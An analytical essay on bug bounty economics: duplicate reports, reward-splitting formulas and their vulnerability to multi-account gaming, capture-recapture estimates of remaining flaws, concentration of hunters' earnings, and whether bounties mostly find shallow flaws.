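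### What hunters do to be first

A hunter's obvious response is to file early. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) argues that the race to file first produces reports without essential details, and that a fuller second report counts as a duplicate even if the vendor would find it more useful. The pressure to file early also works against the proof requirements that programs have been adding, because a hunter who spends two days building a demonstration gives everyone else two more days to file.

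Hunters also compete with the vendor to find flaws first. Mozilla introduced its seven-day window for internal tools after duplicates increased and some hunters had found flaws before those tools did.

Hunters can also respond by going where fewer people have looked. Cuevas and colleagues cite Maillart and others, who found that hunters move quickly to newly opened programs, where easy flaws remain. This makes sense for each hunter but leaves an old program with fewer people just when its remaining flaws take more work to find.

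Some duplicate reports are useful, since a second finder may describe the flaw better or show that it is worse than the vendor thought. But more hunters do not reliably find more flaws. Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024) looked at about three years of contests on Code4rena, a platform where hunters competed to find flaws in smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. For each contest, it identified the smallest group of participants who together had found every significant flaw. The number of finders per contest almost doubled over the period, but the smallest group stayed about the same size.

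Nobody knows who belongs to the smallest group until a contest is over, so the organizers could not simply have invited fewer people. When Consensys Diligence removed the most skilled participants from the data, the total value of the findings fell sharply, but the remaining participants still added some value.

### Splitting the reward

In 2020 Mozilla dropped its "first reporter wins" rule for Firefox and began to split the bounty among everyone who reported the same flaw within 72 hours of the first report. Mozilla explained in *Firefox's Bug Bounty in 2019 and into the Future* (2020) that the old rule frustrated people who ran automated tests on Firefox's daily builds and found a bug hours after someone else.

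Hunters who report the same flaw within 48 hours of each other now share the reward, according to Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program*. If one report is better, they split what the weaker one would have earned, and whoever wrote the better one gets an extra payment. A hunter can therefore spend an afternoon improving a report without risking the whole reward, but someone who files on the third day still gets nothing. The total cost to Mozilla barely changes.

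Smart-contract contests go further. The project offers a fixed prize pool, participants usually have a couple of weeks, and everybody who reports a valid flaw gets a share regardless of who was first. Code4rena's *Awarding* gives the formula for each of the *n* hunters who report the same high-risk flaw:

shares = 10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ *n*

Under Code4rena's rules, the only finder of a high-risk flaw gets 10 shares, two finders get 4.25 each, and five get about 1.04 each. Medium-risk flaws start from 3 shares, and the best report of each flaw earns a 30% bonus. In Code4rena's sample results, the only finder of one high-risk flaw receives $4,799 in a digital dollar currency. For another, found by 19 hunters, the best report pays $22 and an ordinary full-credit report pays $17. Hunters therefore have no reason to rush to file in the first hour, but they have a strong reason to search where others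 won't.

Code4rena announced in May 2026 that it was shutting down, according to BlockBeats' *Code4rena has announced its shutdown* (2026), and Immunefi took over its clients and hunters. Other contest platforms use similar formulas.

Dividing by *n* would be enough to share the money. The 0.85 is there to discourage people from filing the same flaw through several accounts, since each extra report shrinks the total for that flaw by 15%. It doesn't always work, as the pseudonymous auditor Drastic Watermelon (2025), in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, showed. Suppose two people have found a high-risk flaw. If both are honest, each gets 4.25 shares. If one of them files again from a second account, there are three reports:

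10 × 0.85² ÷ 3 ≈ 2.41 shares per report

The cheat collects two payouts of 2.41 shares each, or 4.82 in total, which is 13% more than the 4.25 shares earned without cheating. The honest finder's payout falls from 4.25 shares to 2.41, a loss of 43%.

A sole finder who tries the same trick loses, because 10 shares become 8.5. So the cheat has to guess whether anyone else has found the flaw. If the only possibilities are one rival or none, cheating pays when:

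*p* × 0.57 > (1 − *p*) × 1.5

Here *p* is the chance that there is a rival, and the cheat can expect to profit only if it is above about 73%. The cheat would therefore expect to lose money on an unusual flaw but make money on a mistake that turns up in every contest. Drastic Watermelon points out that some platforms judge reports while a contest is still running, so the cheat can see which flaws have duplicates. Identity and tax checks are a better defence than the formula.

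A harsher formula, with 0.5 in place of 0.85, would also make a second account unprofitable, no matter how many rivals have found the flaw. But two honest finders would then get 2.5 shares each. Five would get 0.125 each, an eightieth of what a sole finder earns, so the contest would be almost back to paying nothing for duplicates.

Nethermind's *Reward Distribution*, the rules of a contest for AI agents, takes the milder approach. A high-severity finding starts with a weight of 16 and loses 1 for each duplicate, down to a minimum of 4. If the agents that found a flaw share its weight equally, an entrant with one rival can raise their share from 7.5 to 9.3, or 24%, by reporting the flaw again from a second account. An entrant who does this when no one else has found the flaw loses only 6%. Nethermind therefore needs to be sure that each entrant runs a single agent.

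### Token payments, warnings and assigned targets

A vendor could instead keep the full reward for the first hunter and pay a small flat sum for each valid duplicate. At $50 each, the duplicates on Bugcrowd would have cost about $300,000 in spring 2019 and $1.1 million in spring 2020, when vendors were paying roughly $3.2 million in total rewards. So vendors would pay the most for duplicates when the extra reports are least useful. Hunters wouldn't gain much either. In the example with 20 competitors, a $50 payment would add about $1.10 to an expected $18 an hour, and it would bring back the temptation to use a second account. Google's grants to proven hunters avoid that temptation because Google pays them before the search begins.

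As Ng describes, Immunefi introduced a tool in November 2026 that can warn hunters of a likely duplicate before they submit the report. They can run the check as often as they like without harming their reputation. A hunter who gets a warning has already spent hours finding the flaw, but the warning saves the time it would take to finish and sort the report. Where a program charges a fee even for duplicates, as Firedancer's does, it could also save the hunter the fee.

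The warning also reveals information. Someone who describes a suspected flaw and sees that it has "known duplicates" learns that other people take it seriously, possibly before the vendor has fixed it. Unlimited tries make this easier to exploit. Immunefi could reduce the risk by limiting checks for new accounts, but that would deny help to the people most likely to file duplicates.

The Linux kernel's documentation now requires people to report AI-found bugs in public, according to Tom's Hardware. Torvalds argues that such bugs are hardly secret, and that a private list makes duplication worse because reporters can't see what others have sent. Tarreau makes a similar point in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* about embargoes, the periods in which a vendor keeps a flaw quiet while it prepares a fix. He calls them pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find again the next day.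 The argument is weaker for a flaw that took rare skill to find, because attackers probably don't know about it until it is published. A program that pays rewards would also have to deal with people who copy public reports.

Finally, a vendor could divide the work among hunters beforehand. Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 17 members of the five best teams in picoCTF 2019, a two-week contest of security puzzles in which 18,201 teams solved at least one. The teams gave each member a specialty, which reduced duplicate work even when members had never met. Cuevas and colleagues suggest that bounty programs should let hunters form teams in the same way. The idea is reasonable, but every puzzle in such a contest has a solution that the organisers know. A hunter assigned to one part of a real product may find nothing, and then nobody can tell whether that part is sound or the hunter missed a flaw.

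### What the overlap reveals

Duplicate reports show a vendor which flaws are easy to find, and it should fix those first because an attacker may find them too. Duplicates also give some indication of how fast the vendor makes repairs, since a flaw can collect them only while it remains open. Oyama and colleagues cite data from the research organisation RAND in which the rate of independent discovery rises from under 1% over 90 days to about 40% over 14 years.

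Overlap can also help estimate how many flaws exist, which bounty programs can't observe. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish appear in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, works with two groups of hunters who search the same software separately.

Say the first group finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 are in both lists. The second group found 12 of the first group's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws there are, the total is:

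30 ÷ 0.30 = 100

Equivalently, the estimate is 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100. The groups found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain. This figure is rough, because the estimate would have been 133 if the overlap had been nine, and 80 if it had been 15.

The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is never true of software. Imagine a product with 20 easy flaws and 180 hard ones. The first group finds 80% of the easy ones and 13.3% of the hard ones, which is 16 + 24 = 40. The second finds 60% and 10%, which is 12 + 18 = 30. If they search independently, the expected overlap is:

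20 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 180 × 0.133 × 0.1 ≈ 9.6 + 2.4 = 12

The counts and the estimate of 100 are the same as before, but the product has 200 flaws. Most of the overlap comes from the easy flaws, so the second group looks more thorough than it is. A vendor that trusted the estimate would expect 42 undiscovered flaws when there are 142, nearly all of them hard.

Ordinary bounty records are a poor basis for the calculation because the vendor fixes flaws along the way, hunters who suspect someone has already reported a flaw may not file, and a warning tool removes duplicates before anyone counts them. Contest records are better because everyone searches the same code over the same weeks, duplicate reports earn something, and Code4rena's clients agreed to leave all but the most urgent flaws unfixed until the contest ended.

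The two groups must also be independent. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, counts a duplicate as an independent rediscovery if a different hunter sent it. That was a fair assumption when most hunters worked by hand. But two people who run the same AI model on the same code will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, so their lists will overlap heavily even if the model has found only a small share of the flaws. A vendor would need groups that use different tools and methods to get a useful estimate. But if it assigns the groups to look for different kinds of flaw, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high.

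## Who finds the flaws and earns the money?

Most hunters who earn a bounty earn only one or two, while a small group finds dozens of flaws. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (Hata, Guo and Babar, 2017) counted rewarded reports in the public halls of fame of 82 programs up to August 2015. About 60% of the 2,504 hunters had earned a single bounty, and the most active 20% had earned 64% of all bounties.

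Out of every 100 hunters, 60 had one bounty and the next 20 had at least two each, so these 80 hunters had at least 100 bounties between them. That was 36% of the total, so the total was at least 278. One-time hunters therefore earned at most about 22% of the bounties, and the top 20 hunters averaged at least about nine each. The real gap was probably wider, because some halls of fame list a name only once, however many flaws that person reported.

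*Fixing a Hole* (Ryan Ellis and colleagues, 2018) studied 61 HackerOne programs over 23 months and Facebook's program over 45 months. According to *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), a review by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, most participants sold one or two flaws. The 7% who sold ten or more collected 1,622 of the 4,145 bounties, or 39%. The top 1% were six people on HackerOne, who averaged 27 flaws each, and seven in Facebook's program, who averaged 39. These 13 people found about a tenth of all the flaws.

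Experts seem to have mattered less on Wooyun, a Chinese platform. In *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors* (2014), Zhao, Grossklags and Chen examined 16,446 reports from 3,254 hunters over three and a half years, or about five each. They concluded that the community as a whole played the key role, rather than a few experts, according to Campus Technology's *Research Examines Role of White Hat Hacker Community* (2015). A follow-up that added HackerOne, *An Empirical Study Of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (2015), found large and growing communities on both platforms. But Wooyun's hunters could test any website without its owner's consent, as Zhao explained in Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*. They had so many targets that there were probably more easy flaws to find.

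It is risky to rank bug bounty programs by how concentrated their findings are among hunters. In *Productivity and patterns of activity in bug bounty programs*, Luna, Allodi and Cremonini (2019) compared HackerOne with a closed program for selected Google employees. They warned that such comparisons can mislead unless the hunters and their incentives are similar.

### How much of the gap could be luck?

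Hunters who were equally able and worked equally hard would still have different totals, just as people who roll a die ten times get different numbers of sixes. Google's main program offers a way to estimate how different. Its 487 successful hunters found 957 flaws, or 1.97 each. If they all found flaws independently and at the same average rate, their totals would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. Google's data include only people who found something, so the calculation has to leave out the zeros. The rate, λ, must then satisfy:

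λ ÷ (1 − e^−λ) = 957 ÷ 487 ≈ 1.97

The solution is λ ≈ 1.55, which gives these totals:

| Flaws found | Hunters expected if only luck differs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 204 |
| 2 | 158 |
| 3 | 81 |
| 4 | 31 |
| 5 to 7 | 13 |
| 8 or more | 0.1 |

Wang and colleagues show individual hunters' totals in charts rather than tables, but another of their findings contradicts the luck-only model. Under that model, with a rate of 1.55, only about 21% of the people who searched would have found nothing, but the vast majority of people who send Google a first report never find a genuine flaw. Many of them may have given up after one attempt, so they may have lacked persistence rather than skill, but hunters clearly differed in skill, effort or both.

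The model also doesn't fit the hunters in *Fixing a Hole*. If six people were 1% of the HackerOne group and seven were 1% of the Facebook group, there were about 1,300 hunters, averaging 3.2 flaws each. If only luck separated them, about two would have found ten or more flaws, but about 90 did. The model also predicts too few one-time hunters. Hunters in Hata's study averaged 2.78 bounties each, so the model predicts that about 21% of them would have had only one, but 60% did.

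In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found the same kind of gap in 35 public HackerOne programs up to February 2016. Among the more productive hunters, the share who found more than *x* flaws in a program fell in proportion to 1/*x*^1.63. About a third of the hunters who found more than ten flaws therefore found more than 20. In the luck-only model for Google, by contrast, one in 65 hunters who found more than three flaws would find more than six.

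### Why some hunters find more

The simplest explanation is that some people work more hours. Someone who finds 20 flaws in 1,000 hours is no faster than someone who finds one in 50. Programs don't record hours, but the differences must be large. In a HackerOne survey of nearly 1,700 hunters, described in Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It* (2018), 14% got at least 90% of their income from bounties, while most got less than half.

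Skill surely matters too, but the evidence for it is indirect. Top hunters report flaws in 20 categories on average, according to HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021). That suggests broad knowledge, but people who send more reports also tend to cover more categories.

The number of flaws a hunter finds is also a poor measure of skill because flaws differ in difficulty. Hata and colleagues surveyed seven active hunters. Those who worked across many programs spent half a day at most on each flaw, while those who concentrated on a few products, mainly the Chromium and Mozilla browsers, typically spent between a day and a week. Seven hunters are too few to establish a general rule, but their answers show how a specialist might rank low on a count of flaws while doing harder work.

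Automation can multiply the output of either kind of hunter. One of the browser specialists reported spending a few hours of personal time and days or weeks of computer time on a flaw. *A Bug Bounty Perspective* (2018) found a large productivity gap among hunters on Open Bug Bounty, a platform for website flaws, and suggested that knowledge and automated tools were the likely causes. A hunter with a tool that recognises a common mistake can check thousands of websites for it with little extra work.

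Private invitations can turn a small initial advantage into a large one. In the earlier example of the race to report first, a hunter expected to earn $8 an hour in a program with 50 hunters and $33 in one with five. If only one of two equally good hunters gets an early invitation to the smaller program, that hunter will soon have a much better record, which may bring more invitations. Luck can therefore explain more of the gap than the Poisson calculation allows, which assumes that one success doesn't make the next more likely.

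Google's data suggest that invitations aren't the whole explanation. Its main program is open to everyone, and the counts of flaws found by 2024's productive newcomers exclude those from special grants and live events. Invitations from Google therefore can't explain these newcomers' results, though the newcomers may have gained experience in other companies' private programs.

### One account, several people

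Some accounts that look like star hunters may be teams. In *Study Club, Labor Union or Start-Up*, Piao and colleagues identified about 2,100 teams and 5,900 hunters from rankings on 85 platforms and conducted 18 interviews. Teams taught their members skills, negotiated with platforms and vendors, and shared revenue. In a 2019 Bugcrowd survey, 35% of hunters said they had worked with others and wanted to do so again.

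If six people report 60 flaws through one account, they appear in a ranking as one hunter with 60 flaws instead of six with ten each. Their income also looks concentrated in one person, even if they divide it equally. A person with several accounts has the opposite effect, making flaws and income look more widely spread than they are. Teams are unlikely to explain most of the gap, because Hata and colleagues left out contributors whose names identified them as companies, laboratories or other teams, and the top 20% still had 64% of the bounties. A team with an ordinary username could have escaped that filter.

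### Does AI widen the gap?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Skilled hunters can use AI to search much faster, as Bynario did when it found more than 50 possible flaws in three weeks. If most of them were real, AI widened the gap between Bynario and an occasional hunter. AI developers can also submit many reports, as Anthropic did when its scanner sent curl 45 claims in one day.

AI also makes it easier to start looking for flaws. Intigriti's jump in first-time submitters shows that more people are trying, but not that more of them succeed. HackerOne found that autonomous tools were best at simple flaws, which are probably the ones beginners used to find. If experts run those tools first, beginners may have fewer flaws left to find. But if everyone runs similar tools, more of the rewards will depend on who files first, which could spread the money more evenly.

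Wang and colleagues ended their main study in 2024 partly to avoid the effects of AI, and they leave open how much AI helps hunters find high-value flaws. A platform could measure the change by comparing the share of distinct flaws found by the top 1% of hunters in 2024 and 2026, listing companies and automated accounts separately.

### From findings to earnings

Earnings are probably even more unequal than findings, because one severe flaw can pay more than dozens of minor ones. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) uses 124,172 public HackerOne reports from January 2014 to November 2021. They came from 14,371 hunters, an average of about 8.6 reports each. Only 19% of the reports showed a cash payment, though vendors may not have disclosed every payment. The visible payments had a mean of $1,047, a median of $300 and a standard deviation of $2,600.

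The large standard deviation means that luck affects income even among hunters who find the same number of flaws. If ten payments are random draws from this distribution, their expected total is $10,470, and the standard deviation of that total is:

$2,600 × √10 ≈ $8,200

Two equally productive hunters could easily end the year thousands of dollars apart. With 100 payments, the expected total is $104,700 and the standard deviation is $26,000, so chance matters much less for the most prolific hunters. Good hunters can also choose programs that pay more, so real payments aren't random draws, and the gap between hunters would be wider still.

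The best-known earnings figures are lifetime totals for a few people. *HackerOne awarded over $300 million bug hunters* (Paganini, 2023) reports that by October 2023, 30 hunters had each earned more than $1 million on HackerOne, and one of them had earned more than $4 million. Together, the 30 had earned at least $33 million, or 11% of all the money the platform had paid out. More than a million people had registered by 2021.

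Averages at large vendors are far lower. Google's 747 paid hunters averaged about $22,900 in 2025, while the top hunter on its leaderboard earned $811,000, according to VPN Central's *Google paid a record $17.1 million for bug reports in 2025*. Salesforce, which sells business software, paid more than $6.2 million that year in a program with 696 participants, an average of about $8,900. The typical hunter probably earned less, because a few large incomes pull up the averages.

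Trail of Bits gives much lower earnings for the top 1% in *Fixing a Hole*. The six leading HackerOne hunters averaged $16,544 a year, and the seven at Facebook averaged $34,255, slightly less than a pest control worker earns in Mississippi. But that comparison treats bug hunting as a full-time job, and Trail of Bits itself suspects that many of these people were security professionals who hunted bugs on the side. The figures also leave out anything they earned on other platforms or in private programs. Trail of Bits sells security audits, which compete with bounties, so it has an interest in making bounties look unattractive. Despite these limitations, the figures are a useful correction to stories about millionaire bug hunters.

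HackerOne's 2018 survey is more encouraging, with about 12% of respondents making $20,000 a year and 3% making $100,000 or more. The 3% can't apply to everyone who signs up. HackerOne had half a million registered hunters in 2019, and if 3% of them had earned $100,000, vendors would have paid:

500,000 × 3% × $100,000 = $1.5 billion

According to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2019* (2019), hunters had earned $62 million on the platform, nearly half of it in the past year. That year's earnings could have paid $100,000 each to at most about 310 people, or 0.06% of those registered.

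The survey mostly reached people who were still active, and those who had done well had more reason to stay. Independent surveys have the same problem. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, only three of the 159 hunters who rated the importance of different factors had worked on bounties for less than a year. Someone deciding whether to start hunting bugs would learn more from the earnings of everyone who registered in a given month, including those who quit.

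### A few large payers

The money also comes from relatively few vendors. HackerOne's 100 largest programs, about 5% of the total, paid 63% of the $81 million that hunters earned in the year to June 2025. The ten largest paid $21.6 million, according to Red Hot Cyber's *100 bug researchers, $32 million!* (2025).

| HackerOne programs | Total paid | Share | Average per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest | $21.6 million | 27% | $2.16 million |
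| Next 90 | About $30 million | About 37% | About $330,000 |
| Other 1,850 or so | About $30 million | About 37% | About $16,000 |

If the ten largest programs halved their rewards and nothing else changed, hunters on the platform would lose 13% of their combined income. The loss would fall mainly on those who specialise in these companies' products, and many hunters do specialise. *Diversity or Concentration*, by Huang, Siegel and colleagues, studied HackerOne hunters who had worked in more than one program between November 2013 and October 2015. On average, 90% of a hunter's valid reports went to three programs, and 96% of the bounties came from three. These averages exaggerate the concentration, because anyone active in only two or three programs counts as 100%.

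Specialisation seems to have increased since then. Wachs found that hunters who sent at least two reports in a year averaged two to three reports per company in HackerOne's early years and nearly four by 2020 and 2021. Learning one company's systems well can make a hunter more productive, but it also leaves the hunter exposed when that company changes what it pays for bugs, as Google did for Chrome in 2026.

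### Should a vendor court experts or widen the crowd?

Ellis and colleagues favour designing programs around the best hunters. They suggest making programs invitation-only, raising the reward with each valid report from the same person, and giving talented hunters grants even if they find nothing. Invitations would also reduce the work of sorting reports. In the figures they cite, only 4 to 5% of reports to the public programs of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. But vendors have to compete for the best hunters' time, since those in the top 1% on HackerOne sent reports to nearly five programs on average.

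Trail of Bits replies that a vendor with a list of experts might as well hire them as consultants. Hiring them gives the vendor more control over what they test, but the vendor has to identify them first, and an open program is one way to do that. Trail of Bits also asks how newcomers could build the record they need to get into an invitation-only system.

Maillart and colleagues argue for a larger crowd and would spend money on recruiting new hunters rather than keeping successful ones. They think each person finds the flaws that suit their particular skills and then runs out of them. In 2016 Uber used its bounty program partly to find experts it could hire. Maillart and colleagues object that this treats hunters as substitutes when they complement one another, and that it could discourage people who don't expect a job.

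The paper's main evidence is that programs with 10% more hunters had about 11% more rewarded flaws. But a large, badly protected product may attract more hunters because it has more flaws to find. If so, recruiting more hunters to a different program wouldn't have the same effect. Bugcrowd's pandemic figures better show what happens when a crowd suddenly grows. The extra hunters found very few additional distinct flaws in public programs, although many were probably beginners. The claim that each hunter soon runs out of flaws to find is hard to assess, because the paper gives the upper limit as about 40 flaws in one passage and 400 in another.

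The choice depends on whether occasional hunters find flaws that experts would miss. We can't tell this from one-time hunters' share of bounties, which is at most 22%, because an expert might have found some of the same flaws a week later. Occasional hunters plausibly do find some that experts would miss. For example, a customer might notice another person's invoice during ordinary use of an online shop where an expert may never open an account. Wang and colleagues describe hunters of this kind at Google but don't test whether they found different flaws from experts.

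The contest data from Consensys Diligence come closer to a test. Without the most skilled participants, the findings lost much of their value, but the other participants still added something. That supports spending most of the extra money on experts while still letting everyone else report flaws. A vendor could check this against its own records by looking at each flaw that a one-time hunter reported first and seeing whether a prolific hunter also reported it before the fix. If a flaw stayed open for months without a second report, that would be some evidence that the experts had missed it.

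## Are the flaws that bounties find mostly shallow?

A vendor should want to know how many of the flaws it pays to learn about are shallow, because experts are worth recruiting mainly if the remaining flaws are hard to find. "Shallow" could mean that a flaw follows a known pattern, that a person could find it quickly, that it does little damage, or that an automated scanner could find it. A flaw can be shallow in some of these senses but not others.

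If a shop's website displays customer reviews exactly as people type them, a hunter can submit code instead of a review, and it will run in the browser of everyone who opens the page. This is cross-site scripting, a well-known flaw that a scanner can test for in every text box on the site. The damage may be slight if only shoppers see the page. But if an administrator reads new reviews while logged in, the code may be able to do anything the administrator can, which makes the flaw severe.

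Now suppose the shop takes $20 off orders of $100 or more. A customer orders two $60 items, pays $100, and returns one for a $60 refund. The customer has bought a $60 item for $40, and can repeat the trick. This is a business logic flaw. An ordinary shopper could find it by accident in minutes, but a scanner would probably miss it because every page works as its programmers intended. In the interview with Help Net Security, Sprague gives refund abuse as an example of what AI is less reliable at finding.

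A flaw that is easy to find can also be severe. One example is the flaw that lets someone open another customer's record by changing a number. HackerOne reports that in financial companies' programs, such flaws let an attacker take over the whole account in 40 to 70% of cases.

### What hunters report

The table gives HackerOne's counts for the year to June 2025. The shares are of all 84,900 valid reports and all $81 million in rewards.

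| Type of flaw | Valid reports | Share of reports | Share of rewards | Change in reports on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 13,197 | 16% | 10% | −14% |
| Improper access control | 8,787 | 10% | 11% | +18% |
| Information disclosure | 8,013 | 9% | 6% | −2% |
| Misconfiguration | 6,105 | 7% | 3% | +29% |
| Insecure direct object reference | 6,016 | 7% | 9% | +29% |
| Business logic error | 2,001 | 2% | 3% | +19% |
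| Code injection | 1,043 | 1% | 2% | −1% |

The first five types make up half of all valid reports, and all five are familiar patterns, but scanners could find only some of them. A tool can often recognise cross-site scripting or an unsafe setting, which together account for 23% of reports, but recognising an access-control flaw requires information about who is supposed to see what.

The majority is clearer when the valid reports are sorted by severity, with about 72% rated below high. The other 28%, about 23,700 reports, were high or critical. The high and critical share was 21% in financial services and 16% in government.

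Cross-site scripting used to account for a larger share of reports. It made up 26% of reported issues in HackerOne's 2017 report, according to HTML Goodies' *HackerOne*. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of cross-site scripting reports rose by only 10%, while valid reports of all kinds rose by 20%. Reports of insecure direct object references more than doubled, and their share of the total rose from roughly 4% to 7%.

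Some of these shifts come from changes in how reports are labeled. HackerOne attributes part of the rise in "improper access control" to more precise sorting of reports that used to go under "improper authorization". In its list for 2022 to 2023, HackerOne ranked improper access control first, with 13% of valid reports, but only because it had split cross-site scripting into subtypes. A change of two or three percentage points is therefore weak evidence of a change in what hunters are finding.

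The mix also depends on the product. In December 2025, 60 of the 149 in-scope reports to Wordfence (40%) described cross-site scripting, but they earned only 27% of the money, at an average of $54.80 each.

Browsers and operating systems attract a different kind of report. Chrome's program, for instance, pays mainly for memory-safety flaws and sandbox escapes, and the browser specialists in Hata's small survey typically needed at least a day per flaw. We can learn little about this work from platform averages, because Google handles Chrome reports itself and only 14% of the hunters HackerOne surveyed in 2025 tested desktop software, while 96% tested web applications.

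Even these flaws are shallow by some measures. A use-after-free error is a well-known type of bug, and Google and Mozilla both run automated tools that find memory errors. But a hunter may need a week and considerable skill to find one that the tools missed and show that an attacker could exploit it.

### How finds and rewards change as a program ages

If hunters take the easy flaws first, a program should yield fewer flaws over time, and the later ones should cost more. Maillart and colleagues found both patterns in their 35 HackerOne programs, using the date and reward of each rewarded flaw from the platform's start in December 2013 to February 2016.

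Most discoveries came within weeks of a program's launch. After the initial peak, the typical weekly number fell in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, a program receives about a third as many flaws in week 16 as in week 1, and about a fifth as many in week 52. Twitter's rate, however, stayed nearly constant, and the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

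Maillart and colleagues then numbered each hunter's finds within a program. The number of hunters who reached their *k*th find fell steeply, while the total they had earned by then rose faster than *k*:

hunters reaching *k* finds ∝ *k*^−1.85

total earned after *k* finds ∝ *k*^1.40

They multiplied the two to get what they call the expected payoff, which fell as *k*^−0.45. When they counted a hunter's finds across all programs instead, the payoff rose slightly, as *k*^0.19. The table shows what the fitted curves imply for a tenth find.

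| | Within one program | Across all programs |
|---|---|---|
| Hunters who reach a tenth find, per 1,000 with a first | 14 | 89 |
| Total earned by then, as a multiple of the first reward | 25 | 17 |
| Expected payoff, as a multiple of that for the first find | 0.35 | 1.55 |

Maillart and colleagues conclude that larger rewards don't make up for the falling odds of finding another bug within one program, so hunters do better by spreading their work across programs. Part of the contrast between the two columns comes from how finds are counted, since anyone with two finds in each of five programs reaches ten in the second column but not in the first.

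The payoff formula is also a poor guide to whether a hunter should continue, because it includes everything the hunter has already earned. A hunter with nine finds needs to know the chance of a tenth and what the tenth alone would pay. On the same curves, 28% of hunters with one find in a program go on to a second, while 82% of those with nine go on to a tenth. The tenth also pays about 3.4 times as much as the first, so continuing looks more attractive after each success.

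Hunters who reach nine finds were probably more skilled or more committed from the start. The curves compare different people, so they can't show that any one hunter's chances decline. That weakens the paper's claim that each person soon exhausts the flaws that suit their skills.

Maillart and colleagues also tested whether new programs draw hunters away from old ones. On average, each new program was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at each existing program in the month it opened. When they compared each program with itself over time, this loss shrank with age and disappeared at about 16 months, although they had expected the oldest programs to lose most. Hunters who like new targets may already have left by then. Higher rewards at the new programs also seemed to draw reports away, but only one version of the analysis found this, and weakly.

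None of this measures depth directly, because the data don't include the flaws' types, their severity or the hours spent finding them. The best indirect evidence is the price of later flaws. A program's total payout grew as *k*^1.27, where *k* is the number of flaws found, so the hundredth flaw cost about 4.4 times as much as the first. Later flaws may have been harder to find or more severe, but vendors may instead have raised rewards as their programs matured. Cuevas and colleagues cite the paper as showing that hunters flock to new programs for "higher payouts and easier bugs". The paper does show that hunters move to new programs, but nobody measured whether the bugs there were easier.

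A vendor can partly renew an old bounty program by adding systems to its scope. HackerOne says that programs that updated their scope in the last six months get more than four times as many submissions as those that last updated it over 18 months ago. But a submission isn't necessarily a confirmed flaw, and a vendor that keeps its scope current probably also answers hunters faster, which could itself attract submissions.

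### Four possible reasons for the skew

Shallow flaws may be **more common**. Programmers write thousands of text boxes and far fewer refund systems, so they have more chances to make familiar mistakes. If so, vendors that prevent such mistakes should receive fewer reports of them, and some evidence suggests they do. HackerOne's *8th Annual Hacker-Powered Security Report* says companies building on blockchains get 65% fewer cross-site scripting reports than the industry average. It credits their efforts to remove common flaws, although such companies may also have fewer ordinary web pages to attack.

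Shallow flaws may also pay better per hour. By HackerOne's averages for the year to June 2025, a cross-site scripting report earned about 39% as much as a code injection report. If both are equally likely to earn a reward, cross-site scripting pays more per hour whenever it takes less than 39% of the time. Many people look for easy flaws, so more of those reports are duplicates, which lowers the threshold. If half of the cross-site scripting reports and a tenth of the code injection reports go unpaid because someone else reported the flaw first, the threshold is 21%.

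HackerOne examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a program cut its bounties by at least 20%. Valid reports fell by an average of 22% between the 12 weeks before the cut and the 12 weeks after. HackerOne writes that critical reports "dropped by half", which would suggest that hunters abandon the hardest work first. But its graphic gives 50% as the share of programs where critical reports declined, and Williams reads the figure the same way in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*. On that reading, critical reports didn't decline in the other half of the programs. HackerOne doesn't compare these programs with others that kept their bounties, so some of the fall could be due to the programs getting older. Google provides better evidence that pay affects which kinds of flaws hunters report, because the share of flaws in its most important systems grew after it raised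 its bounties in July 2024.

A third possibility is that **scope rules exclude deep testing**. Hunters usually see a product from outside, and the rules may forbid testing internal systems or disrupting a live service. According to a HackerOne press release on Business Wire, penetration tests find more systemic problems such as misconfigurations, while bounties most often find cross-site scripting. Hunters' limited access could explain the difference, but so could the purpose of penetration tests, which vendors often commission to meet a compliance standard. Misconfiguration is also a doubtful example of a deep flaw, because it earns hunters less per report than cross-site scripting.

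HackerOne's eighth annual report also links deeper findings to broad scope. Programs in which more than 30% of valid reports are rated high or critical severity use an average of 56 hunters, compared with 97 in other programs, and HackerOne says that the most successful vendors combine a broad scope with a small, trusted group. Because these vendors do both, the figures can't separate the effect of scope from that of group size. Older programs may also have fixed their minor flaws already, which would raise the share of severe reports regardless of scope or group size.

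Finally, vendors may **record shallow flaws more readily** than deep ones. An engineer can reproduce a cross-site scripting flaw in a minute and file it under a standard name. A hunter who reports the refund trick has to persuade the shop that it never meant to allow the trick. If the shop disagrees, it may mark the report "informative" and leave it out of the count of valid flaws. Vendors may also record an attack that combines three minor flaws under the name of just one.

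These explanations could all be partly true, and counts of valid reports by type are consistent with any of them. A vendor could run experiments to tell them apart.

| Possible reason | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow flaws are more common | Pay a team by the hour to examine the whole product | The team finds much the same mix as hunters do |
| They pay better per hour | Raise the reward for one hard type of flaw and nothing else | Reports of that type grow faster than the rest |
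| Scope excludes deep testing | Give the same hunters source code or internal access at the same prices | Deeper flaws start to appear |
| Vendors record them more readily | Have outsiders regrade rejected reports without seeing the verdicts | They reinstate complex reports more often than simple ones |

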